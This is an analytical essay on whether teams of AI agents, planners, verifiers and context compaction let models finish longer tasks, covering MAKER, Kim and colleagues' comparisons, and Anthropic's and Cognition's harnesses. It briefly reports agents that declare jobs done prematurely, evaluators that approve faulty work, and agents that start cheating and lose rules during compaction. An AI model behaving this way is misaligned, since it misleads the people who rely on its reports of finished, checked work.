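The 90% figure is much too optimistic for most real work. It assumes that each retry of a failed part is independent of earlier tries, but agents often fail the same task on every attempt. METR reported that GPT-5 did so on about a third of tasks near its horizon. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Suppose that 15% of the two-hour parts are beyond the model's ability and that it completes the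 rest correctly 90% of the time, which keeps the average at 77%. With three tries per part, the project then succeeds only 27% of the time. More tries would barely help, because the chance that all eight parts are within the model's ability is 0.85 to the eighth power, or about 27%. Even if only 5% of parts are beyond its ability and the average is still 77%, the project succeeds only 63% of the time with three tries per part.

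Verifiers make mistakes too. One that accepts every correct part but also a fifth of the faulty ones would reduce the 90% to 60%. In software, a verifier is often a set of tests. If the model writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding of the job can end up in both.

The finished parts also have to work together, so a hierarchy keeps its advantage only if something checks the joined work as well as the parts. On the bus website, the timetable reader and the route finder may each pass their own tests but write late departures in different formats, and the site would then leave out the night buses. Suppose joining the eight parts is itself a two-hour task, which the agent does once without a check. Overall success then drops from 90% to 70%, slightly below the 73% for three checked tries at the undivided task.

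### A million moves without an error

The most extreme test of splitting and checking uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out all the moves themselves usually succeeded with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with larger stacks.

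In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Their system, MAKER, starts a new agent for every move, so no agent has to remember more than one move. Each agent gets the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It replies with the next move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program passes that position to the next agent.

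MAKER has no verifier that knows the right answer, and relies on agreement between agents. It puts the same question to the model repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. If each vote is correct with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer (the worst case), the probability of choosing the correct answer is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 99.9%, a single vote per move would give almost no chance of finishing. With k = 3, the system makes a wrong move about once in a billion moves and has a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error. At p = 99%, that chance is only 34% with k = 3, but 99% with k = 4. If p is below 50%, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely.

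The total cost is roughly

c × s × k / (v(2p − 1))

where c is the price of one response, s the number of steps and v the share of responses that the system keeps. The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of s, so a task with a thousand times as many steps costs somewhat more than a thousand times as much. Giving each agent more steps is far more expensive, because two agents agree only if their whole sequences of moves match. With 99% accuracy per step, agents that each made 1,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much in total as agents that each made one.

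MAKER also discards responses that seem confused, which it identifies by a length of more than 750 tokens or the wrong format, without checking whether they are right. In the experiment, the error rate was around one in a thousand for shorter responses and rose to about one in ten beyond 700 tokens. Long responses were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The more important effect was on moves that repeatedly attracted the same kind of mistake, which can defeat a vote. Discarding suspect responses reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

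The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most needed only the first three votes, but move 10,241 took 18. Several agents read one peg upside down, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. The two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print give the same move but different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as separate candidates. The correct answer won, but the agents' shared mistake violates the formula's assumption that errors on different votes are independent.

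The success depended on a good deal of human help. The researchers decided what counted as a step, and every prompt contained a complete strategy: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other move, and in between make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The paper acknowledges that it tests how well models execute a strategy, not whether they have the insight to find one. The models often suggest the same strategy without being given it, so the help may not have been decisive here. On a real project, most of the work would be finding a way to divide the task into such small steps.

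Meyerson and colleagues describe the result as a "multi-agent advantage", a solution that no single agent could have reached, but that is hard to defend. The million agents were one model that began each move with an empty context window. A single agent could do the same by clearing its context after every move and voting on its own answers. The experiment also excluded tools. An agent with a command line could write a short program that prints every move, as a human programmer would, so the puzzle may be a task of minutes by METR's measure. Although it has a million steps, each depends only on the current position, unlike the repairs in METR's debugging example.

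The paper also reports a small experiment in which agents divided the task themselves. Some proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. The system repeated this up to a fixed depth, then solved the smallest pieces and combined the results. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, well above a single agent using the same model. This is closer to a real hierarchy of planners and workers, although multiplication has well-known rules for splitting it.

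### Errors that breed errors

The compounding-error calculation assumes that p, the probability of getting a step right, stays the same throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues found that p can fall, partly because of the model's own mistakes.

Models were given a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

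To find out why, the researchers filled the model's context window with a history of earlier answers, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with a perfect history, smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, presumably because the context had become long. Very large models largely overcame that problem. But every model, including the large ones, did worse as the share of errors in the history increased. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, and another wrong answer is a plausible continuation of a history full of them.

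The researchers also tried several remedies. Removing older turns from the context helped considerably, but this task requires only the latest total, so removing them could do no harm. Asking the models to check their earlier work had mixed results, since checking used up the context window and introduced new mistakes. A majority vote over many answers helped only a little. Voting probably worked better in MAKER because each agent reasoned briefly about a short, clean prompt, so the individual votes were nearly always right.

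Reasoning made the largest difference. Versions of Qwen3 trained to think before answering were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. If that held for all reasoning models, a fresh worker's error-free history would give it no advantage over an agent that had been making mistakes for hours.

Later work suggests that the problem is smaller in strong reasoning models but has not gone away. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with a failed attempt at the same question already in the context. The models did worse than they did without the failed attempt, and their new solutions resembled it. The effect was largest in small open models, but frontier models also lost some accuracy. Telling a model that the earlier attempt was wrong generally did not remove the effect. One small model, GPT-OSS-20B,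 got steadily worse as it repeatedly revised its own work.

The two results are compatible. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning models' context contained wrong answers to earlier steps but not the reasoning behind them, and the models could do the next sum without referring to those answers. In *Contextual Drag*, the context contained a full, mistaken line of reasoning about the same problem the model had to solve. An agent that spends a day on one difficult bug is closer to the second situation.

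*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested newer commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It ran each problem 50 times with and without an earlier error in the conversation, and compared which problems the models got right. The correlation between the two conditions was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's reliability on a problem without an earlier error is therefore an imperfect guide to its reliability after one, though the correlations do not measure how much accuracy it loses.

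Models could in principle notice their errors and recover, but *FoE* (2026) found that reasoning models corrected very few of their mistakes when they reflected on their work. They often began to reconsider but returned to their original line of thought, or reworded the faulty logic without fixing it. Training may help. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes a method that starts models from the opening of a failed attempt and rewards them for reaching the right answer, which made them better at recovering from early mistakes. All these experiments predate the strongest models of late 2026, and developers have good reason to train models to recover from errors.

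For now, giving a problem to a new worker when the first gets stuck is a sensible precaution, though a lone agent can get much the same benefit by restarting with a clean context. Both approaches require a choice about how much of the earlier work to pass on, because a full transcript includes the failed reasoning along with the facts, while a worker given nothing may spend its first hours repeating repairs that have already failed.

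## Experiments that compare one agent with several

None of the scaffolds in METR's February test had a planner dividing the work among worker agents. Other researchers have compared single agents with such teams, usually on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. None of these experiments measured how the success rate falls as tasks take people longer to complete, so none produced a time horizon. A team can score higher or finish sooner than a single agent without being able to complete longer tasks.

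### Five arrangements of the same model

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made the most systematic comparison. The researchers, from Google and MIT, ran nine models in five arrangements with the same instructions and tools. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

Suppose the task is to judge how a merger will affect a company's profits. A single agent searches and reads until it has an answer. In the independent arrangement, three agents work on the question separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In peer debate, three agents exchange findings over three rounds and try to agree. In the centralised arrangement, a planner assigns parts of the question to three workers, checks their reports and can assign more work for up to five rounds. The hybrid arrangement also has a planner,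 but lets the workers message one another.

Four of the six benchmarks had 50 to 100 tasks each. The other two, software repairs and command-line jobs, had only 20 each because they were expensive to run. The table gives success rates averaged over the models. The independent agents' rates for finance, web research and office tasks are calculated from percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

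| Benchmark | One agent | Three independent agents | Planner with three workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

The largest gain was in financial analysis, where a planner raised success by 81% in relative terms. The single agent looked at one source after another and examined none of them in depth. The planner gave news and regulation to one worker, company filings to another and the effects on operations to a third, then combined their reports. But three agents with no planner reached about 55% success, so roughly 70% of the gain came from having more agents.

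Crafting tasks had the largest losses. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a player looks up the recipe, moves the stone to a grid and crafts the wall. The single agent did this in three turns. The planner assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary. Much of this loss therefore occurred because the planner had to delegate every job, and a planner that was free to do small jobs itself could avoid it.

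On the other benchmarks, the planner made little difference to performance or lowered it. Across all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team, average performance was 0.3% lower than with one agent.

These scores do not convert into time horizons, because the slope of METR's curve comes from METR's own tasks and nobody checked it on these. If the typical slope did apply, a rise from 35% to 63% on tasks of one length would correspond to a horizon nearly four times as long, and the fall in crafting from 57% to 28% would correspond to one only a quarter as long. Finance questions typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiment shows that a team can answer more questions of that length, but not whether it can answer more questions that take a day.

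### How errors spread, and the 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also used the tokens in each run's record to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Relative to a single agent, they put this "error amplification" at 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peer debate, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for a planner with workers. My Weird Prompts' *Making Multi-Agent AI Actually Work* wrongly presents 4.4 as a fourfold multiplication of errors. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, and the amplification figure did not predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other properties of the teams.

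Their counts of particular mistakes are more useful. One mistake was failing to use information that the agents had already established, which is how the bus site lost its midnight rule. Its rate was 8.3% with a planner and 24.1% with independent agents, against a baseline of 16 to 25%. This is direct evidence that a planner can reduce context loss, though only in short runs. Misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures rose from 1.8% with a planner alone to 12.4% in the hybrid, which also let workers message one another.

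Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They reason that a good single agent leaves few failures to fix, while the overhead of coordination remains. Three newer models fit this pattern on web research. The best team of agents raised GPT-5.2's score only from 45% to 48%, but raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%.

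The exact threshold deserves little weight. It comes from a regression, a formula fitted to predict success from properties of the model, team and task. The study has 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, but only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark are not independent evidence. When the analysis adjusts for this, the term for the fading gain is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues still call the fading gain their most robust finding and cite p = 0.004, but that value belongs to a different term, which shows only that teams also tend to do well where one agent does well. The averages don't follow the threshold closely either. In command-line work, one agent succeeded 34% of the time and adding a planner made results worse, while in office tasks one agent succeeded 63% of the time and peer debate still brought a small gain.

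If the gain does fade as single agents improve, that would be encouraging for orchestration on long tasks, because any model's success rate falls below 45% once tasks are long enough. A team would then help most on tasks just beyond the single agent's horizon. However, the command-line results suggest that a low single-agent success rate is not enough for a team to help, and that the work must also divide well.

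### Anthropic's research system and Cognition's objection

The best-known product built on this principle is the research feature in Anthropic's assistant Claude. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a lead agent that plans the research and starts subagents to search different parts of the question in parallel. Each subagent has its own context window and returns its findings to the lead agent, which combines them. The lead agent saves its plan to memory in case its context window fills up. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, according to passages quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

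On Anthropic's internal research test, the multi-agent system did 90.2% better than a single agent running Claude Opus 4. That is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 45% to 86%. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that the system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat.

Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores on BrowseComp, a public benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. This makes extra tokens a leading explanation for the 90.2% gain, but it does not mean that they account for 80% of it. The variance is between runs or configurations on BrowseComp, whereas the gain compares two systems on a different test. Giving the single agent 3.75 times its usual token budget would have tested this explanation more directly.

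Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave the opposite advice the same month in an essay called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. In his example, as summarised in *Cognition / Devin*, two subagents build parts of a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that doesn't look as if it belongs in a game. The planner then has to combine the mismatched pieces. Sending both subagents the user's original request would not prevent this, because earlier messages and tool results also affect what the request means.

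Yan argues that every action involves unstated decisions, which conflict when agents cannot see one another's work. In a session recorded in jxnl.co's *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025), he recommended giving subagents everything the main agent has seen and done. But subagents working in parallel from identical histories can still choose different styles or interfaces, or write the same code twice. Sharing everything also gives up the short, uncluttered context that is one of a subagent's main benefits.

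Treating reading and writing separately, as LangChain's *how and when to build multi agent systems* does, makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Two agents that read the same document waste some tokens, but two that write incompatible code create a fault that somebody has to find. Anthropic's subagents mostly read. Kim and colleagues' results fit this distinction only loosely. Using several agents helped a lot in financial research and hurt badly in crafting, where every action changes the shared situation. But adding a planner didn't help in web research, which is also reading.

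Both companies have since moderated their positions. Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, recommends starting with one agent. It describes customers who spent months building elaborate teams of agents, then found that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. In Anthropic's tests, teams typically used three to ten times as many tokens as one agent for equivalent tasks. In one experiment, a team of a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens to coordinate than to do the work itself.

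The guide therefore advises dividing work so that agents need to pass little information to each other. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows why it made each choice. Anthropic makes an exception for a verifier, which needs only the finished work and clear criteria. However, verifiers often approve work after running only one or two tests that pass. Anthropic also says that the main benefit of parallel agents is thoroughness, and that a team often takes longer overall than one agent because it does much more computation.

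Cognition now sells teams of agents, and its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) announced a version of Devin that divides a large job among other copies, each on its own virtual machine. Cognition does this because, it says, an agent's focus degrades as material accumulates in a long session. Its examples are jobs that divide easily into independent parts, such as checking every page of an application or replacing a set of icons throughout a codebase. In April 2026, Yan wrote on Cognition's blog that "a narrower class" of team now works, in which several agents contribute ideas but all changes are made in a single line of work.

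Cognition also runs hierarchies on "week-long tasks" that involve several sets of code changes, according to *multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, ZenML's summary of Yan's April article. "Week-long" could refer to the agents' run time or to a week of an expert's work. Cognition's account describes what the company deployed and includes no controlled comparison with one agent.

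### Giving one agent the same number of tokens

A fair test gives the single agent as many tokens as the whole team. Kim and colleagues tried to do this, and report an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt under every arrangement. Some of their other figures seem inconsistent with that. The planner's team and the single agent had almost the same overall success rate, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. The turn limits were also unequal. A single agent could take up to ten turns, while a team of three workers could take 45, because each worker had three turns in each of five rounds.

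If the teams did get more computation than the single agent, their failure to do better on average is stronger evidence against them. Their gain in financial analysis is then weaker evidence that coordination helps, because one agent with the same computation might have closed part of the gap.

There is little other evidence from comparisons at equal budgets. My Weird Prompts reports second-hand that single agents match or beat teams at equal token use on questions that require linking several facts (multi-hop reasoning). Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study by Smit and colleagues, in which debates between agents did not reliably beat simpler methods, such as asking one model several times and taking the most common answer. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that the benefit of teams shrinks as models improve.

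With equal budgets, a team of agents still appears to outperform a single agent on some research tasks that divide cleanly into separate parts, but its advantage seems to disappear or reverse on most other tasks. This conclusion applies only to short tasks. Kim and colleagues' study used an average of 4,800 tokens, while METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million, more than 1,600 times as many. No agent comes close to filling its context window at 4,800 tokens, so the study could not test whether a hierarchy helps once one agent has too much to keep track of.

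Equal budgets also limit the useful size of a team. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Their fitted formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with seven for one. They estimate that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens left to reason well. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a different optimum for building applications, around eight agents, where token use per agent was lowest. But total token use kept rising as the team grew, and low use per agent doesn't show better work, because each member of a large team may have little to do.

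### A recent hierarchy with parts removed

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence for hierarchy. In its two-layer system, a planner keeps a tree of subtasks and records which ones depend on others. When a subtask is small enough, the planner hands it to a local coordinator, which sends out workers to research and verify. The planner doesn't divide a dependent subtask until the results it depends on have arrived.

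One question in the experiments asked for the year a radio station began broadcasting. To answer it, the system had to identify an author of a 1993 role-playing-game supplement who also published a children's book in 2015, then find the station that carried his father's programme. The planner first had workers find the supplement's four authors, then created a subtask to check which of them had written the children's book. A version that planned everything in advance could not use those names, so it also searched for children's authors who had worked on role-playing games and compared the two lists. Both versions found the right year, but planning in stages took fewer subtasks.

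If all the finished subtasks still do not answer the question, the planner can rebuild the tree once, keeping the evidence it has gathered.

Deng and colleagues compared this system with two single-agent scaffolds and with Agent Team, in which one main agent sends out subagents in parallel. All four used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table gives scores in percent.

| Benchmark | ReAct (one agent) | DeepSeek Harness (one agent) | Agent Team | HTN-Orchestrate |
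|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 73.9 | 80.3 | 87.3 | 89.7 |
| FrontierScience (research problems) | 25.0 | 31.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad problems) | 74.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| SUPERChem (chemistry) | 65.2 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 73.4 |
| PRL-Bench (physics research) | 36.1 | 39.9 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

HTN-Orchestrate came first on all five, a better result for a hierarchy than Kim and colleagues found. The simpler team scored below a single agent, DeepSeek Harness, on the olympiad and physics problems. The choice of single-agent scaffold changed the BrowseComp score by more than six points, so a comparison with only ReAct would have exaggerated the benefit of a team.

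In an ablation test, the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and ran each version on 200 BrowseComp questions to find out which parts mattered.

| Version | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 184 |
| All planning done in advance | 181 |
| One agent per subtask, with no local team | 179 |
| No rebuilding of the plan | 179 |

The differences of three to five questions are too small to show that any one part helps. Even if the full system had answered five extra questions correctly and lost none, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. If the two versions had disagreed on 15 questions and split them ten to five, the figure would be about 30%.

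Other measurements give some support to planning in stages. Planning everything in advance raised the median completion time from 25 to 30 minutes and the median number of worker runs from 14 to 16. The full system rebuilt its plan on 35 questions and answered 27 of them correctly. It would probably have answered most of those 27 without rebuilding, because removing the feature reduced the total number of correct answers by only five.

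On the same 200 questions, ReAct answered 158 correctly, the hierarchy with one agent per subtask answered 179, and the full system with local teams answered 184. Most of the full system's advantage over ReAct therefore came from some combination of the plan, the separate contexts and the additional computation. The ablations cannot separate these, because none gave a single agent as many tokens as the hierarchy used. The full system used an average of 21 worker runs on questions it answered correctly and 47 on those it got wrong.

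The researchers also limited the hierarchy to two levels below the original question, and most finished trees had about four subtasks. HTN-Orchestrate was faster than Agent Team on 112 of the 165 questions that both answered correctly. However, Deng and colleagues did not group the questions by how long people take to answer them, so neither the system's speed nor its higher scores show that it can complete longer tasks.

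### Epoch AI's case for parallel work

Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that parallel work becomes more valuable as tasks lengthen, partly because it saves more waiting time. If four workers share 80% of a job equally and the remaining 20% has to happen in order, the run takes 40% of its original time. That saves six minutes on a ten-minute run and six hours on a ten-hour one. Developers benefit as well as users, because they can test changes to a model sooner.

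Dividing work among agents also saves computer memory. A model stores data for every token in its context, so an agent that does five unrelated parts in a row still holds the data from the first four while it works on the last. If five agents do one part each, each agent holds only the data for its own part.

These savings make long runs cheaper or faster, but they don't make any previously impossible task possible. In the example, the run takes at least 20% of its original time, however many workers are added. METR's horizon is meant to measure serial labour, which is closest to the part of the run that workers cannot share.

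Epoch AI's point about context windows is more relevant to the length of tasks AI systems can complete. A long task may need more tokens than one agent can use well in a single context, and a team can spread them over several. If so, a team could finish tasks on which one agent would lose track, however long it ran. Better single agents have weakened this argument since 2025. Anthropic notes that compaction now lets one agent keep effective memory over much longer work, and AISI's results with larger token budgets also suggest that one agent can handle longer tasks.

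Epoch AI acknowledges that large gains require tasks whose parts share little context, and that nobody knows what fraction of tasks fit that description. It believes most economically important tasks do, partly because agents can exchange information as they work. Kim and colleagues' benchmarks give little support to this belief, since only financial analysis showed a large gain. A direct test would use tasks that people have been timed on, ranging from half an hour to several days, give the single agent and the team equal token budgets, and check whether the team's advantage grows with task length.

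Such a test might also need different models. Epoch AI expected developers to stop writing agents' roles by hand and instead train models to start and coordinate copies of themselves. That has begun to happen, and Deng and colleagues list several systems that learn by trial and error how to delegate. Kim and colleagues used fixed arrangements with models they had not trained for teamwork, so their results may understate what a trained team can do. However, ZenML reports that Cognition still has difficulty getting models to communicate and delegate well.

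## Passing a long job from one session to the next

Kim and colleagues' runs were too short to fill a context window. A long coding run can produce several hundred thousand tokens, which is more than many windows hold. When the window fills, the scaffold has to remove something before the agent can continue. A bigger window delays this, but, as Chen and colleagues point out, an agent with a very long context can still start every session with no memory of earlier ones.

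### Three ways to continue

Suppose the agent building the bus website has filled its context window. It has learned the 24:10 convention, finished the timetable reader and rejected two ways of finding routes because they were too slow.

The usual remedy is compaction. The scaffold counts tokens after each turn, and when they fill most of the context window, typically 90 to 95%, it has the model summarize the whole history. It then tells the agent to continue in a new context that contains only the summary. The work continues almost without a break, but the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out, such as why it rejected a method. Most popular agents use this kind of summary, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), and Codex shows users a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

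A scaffold can instead have the agent write progress files before its session ends, recording what is finished, what is broken and what comes next. A new agent with an empty context window then reads these files and the record of code changes, and starts the next task. The new agent doesn't see the earlier failed attempts, which could have misled it, but it loses everything that wasn't written down and spends time and tokens working out the state of the project. If the old session ran out of context halfway through a feature, the notes may not mention that feature.

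A main agent can also keep its context window from filling by delegating to a worker that returns only a short report. The worker might read thirty documents and test four route-finding methods, then send back one paragraph naming the best. The main agent never receives the evidence behind that paragraph, or any discovery the worker didn't recognise as important. In the session jxnl.co recorded, Yan compared passing work between agents to a game of telephone.

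All three remedies require the model or its developer to choose what to keep before knowing what later work will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that these choices are irreversible unless the scaffold stores the full history somewhere else.

### What compaction loses

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how much compaction hurts performance on long jobs. Their agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt command-line programs without seeing the source code, and gave small language models extra training. The researchers forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The OpenAI models compacted their history 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest threshold, while most models did so only once or twice at the highest.

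The scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, hardly changed across settings. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at settings of 260,000 tokens or more. The test covered only three papers and two programs, with two runs per task and setting, so it could have missed modest losses in the stronger models.

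No other method beat an ordinary summary. Saving the complete history to a file the agent could consult did not raise scores. Using a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write the summaries made little difference for Opus 4.6 but lowered GPT-5.4's score on the papers from 0.59 to 0.43.

Compaction preserved the rules of the job much less well. The programming task had three: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the models were explicitly asked to include constraints. Each summary draws on the one before, so a rule that has been omitted is unlikely to return. Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

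Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information was stored. An agent could recover its progress by rereading its code, but the rules existed only in the context. They found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. Summaries lost 6% of the users' instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

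A benchmark score can therefore stay level while the agent loses its instructions. METR's time horizon depends on whether the finished work passes, so an agent could keep the same horizon through thirty compactions even if it no longer had any record that it was supposed to stay off the internet. In these experiments, the lost rules did not explain when agents started to cheat, because cheating began before the first compaction. A scaffold can preserve the original rules simply by copying the user's first message word for word into every new context, but this does not preserve instructions the user adds later.

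Compaction can also raise scores when the context window is small for the amount of reasoning the agent does. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports that in this case its method increased the solve rate on a set of long software repairs by 12 percentage points without using more tokens.

### Anthropic's progress files

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) reports that compaction was not enough to build a large application. Even Opus 4.5, running in a loop over many context windows, fell short of production quality when asked to build a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat website.

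The agent failed in two ways. Early in the project, it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, it found half-finished code with no explanation and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Later, the agent would start a new session, see that much of the application already worked, and declare the whole job done.

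Anthropic's solution begins with a set-up agent that runs once. It writes a progress file, a script that starts the application, and a list of more than 200 features, each marked as failing. One entry gives five steps for checking the button that opens a new chat. *Seven Mental · 心智七篇* summarises the routine that every later session follows. The coding agent reads the progress file and the history of code changes, builds one feature, tests it in a web browser, saves the code and marks the feature as passing, which is the only change it may make to the list.

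The list prevents both failures fairly directly. An agent that works on one feature at a time is less likely to run out of context, and an agent that finds 120 failing entries has a reason not to stop. But if the set-up agent forgets a feature, it will stay off the list, and the coding agent judges whether its own work passes. Other projects have used similar files, including progress notes for a C compiler and a guide that Cursor's agents wrote for one another.

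### A planner, a builder and an evaluator

Agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to solve this by adding a separate verifier.

The system has three agents. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification but leaves out technical details, because a mistake in them would spread to everything built on them. A builder then works in "sprints", one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the builder and an evaluator exchange files until they agree on what counts as finished. The evaluator then clicks through the running application as a user would and grades it. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the builder gets a list of faults.

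Rajasekaran ran Opus 4.5 first alone and then in this system, both times with the same one-sentence request for a program that lets people design and play simple video games.

| | One agent | Planner, builder and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Run time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Plan | None beyond the request | 16 features in ten sprints |
| Result | Editors opened, but the game ignored the player's input | Playable game, with rough physics and a wall that blocked the level |

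The organised run was clearly better, since the central feature of what the lone agent built did not work. The evaluator caught many smaller faults, such as a tool for filling a rectangle that filled only two of its corners. Rajasekaran had to read the evaluator's logs and rewrite its instructions several times before it became this useful. Early versions found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work.

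Each setup was run once, and the person who designed the system judged the results. The $200 would have paid for 22 attempts by the lone agent, or for one in which it kept testing and repairing its game for hours. Playing the game once would have exposed its worst fault. The planner had also made the job much larger, so the two runs did not attempt the same task. No one estimated how long a person would need for either version, so the result can't be used to calculate a time horizon.

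The comparison also provides little evidence about dividing labour among workers, because one builder wrote all the code. The system added a longer specification, an outside check and much more computation.

### Parts that stronger models made unnecessary

Rajasekaran treats each part of a scaffold as an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and some of those assumptions stopped being true within months. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it approached its perceived context limit, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not stop this, so the earlier scaffold cleared the context window completely between sessions. Opus 4.5 largely lacked the behavior, and the resets became what Anthropic's engineers called "dead weight".

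Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the rest. Cutting many parts at once made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so he removed them one at a time instead. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, which gave him another reason to simplify.

| Part of the scaffold | What it was for | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context for each session | Stopping the model from finishing early | Removed for Opus 4.5 |
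| Sprints | Keeping the builder on one feature | Removed for Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | Finding faults the builder missed | Kept, but checks the whole build instead of each sprint |
| Planner | Making the specification ambitious enough | Kept |

He tested the reduced version by having it build a music-production program that runs in a web browser. The run took three hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70. The builder first worked for over two hours without sprints. The evaluator then found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button recorded nothing. The finished program was far from professional but could produce a short song.

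Planning cost 46 cents, and the three rounds of checking cost about $10. The verifier also led to second and third rounds of building, which cost another $43. There was no solo run for comparison, so nobody can tell how much the verifier improved the program.

Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth using when a task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone. Opus 4.6 could do more alone than Opus 4.5, so checks that the older model had needed became wasteful on many tasks. On this account, a scaffold helps with tasks of a given length only until models can do them reliably without it, though the same scaffold may still help with harder tasks.

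Later evidence points the same way but is mostly informal. On one coding benchmark, Opus 4.6 had scored 77% in Claude Code and 93% in Cursor, a rival coding tool. In *Harness as a Service*, danjcleary reran the benchmark with newer models and found gaps of only 0.2 points for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The smaller gaps may partly reflect a ceiling effect, because a model that scores 93% can gain only seven more points. The benchmark also uses ordinary coding tasks, which give a tool little chance to benefit from delegating to many subagents.

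Anthropic has also simplified its own products, cutting its standing instructions for Opus 4.8 from 2,686 words to 830, according to Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*. Weaker models still get the long version. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, while earlier models had struggled to play the game even with extra tools.

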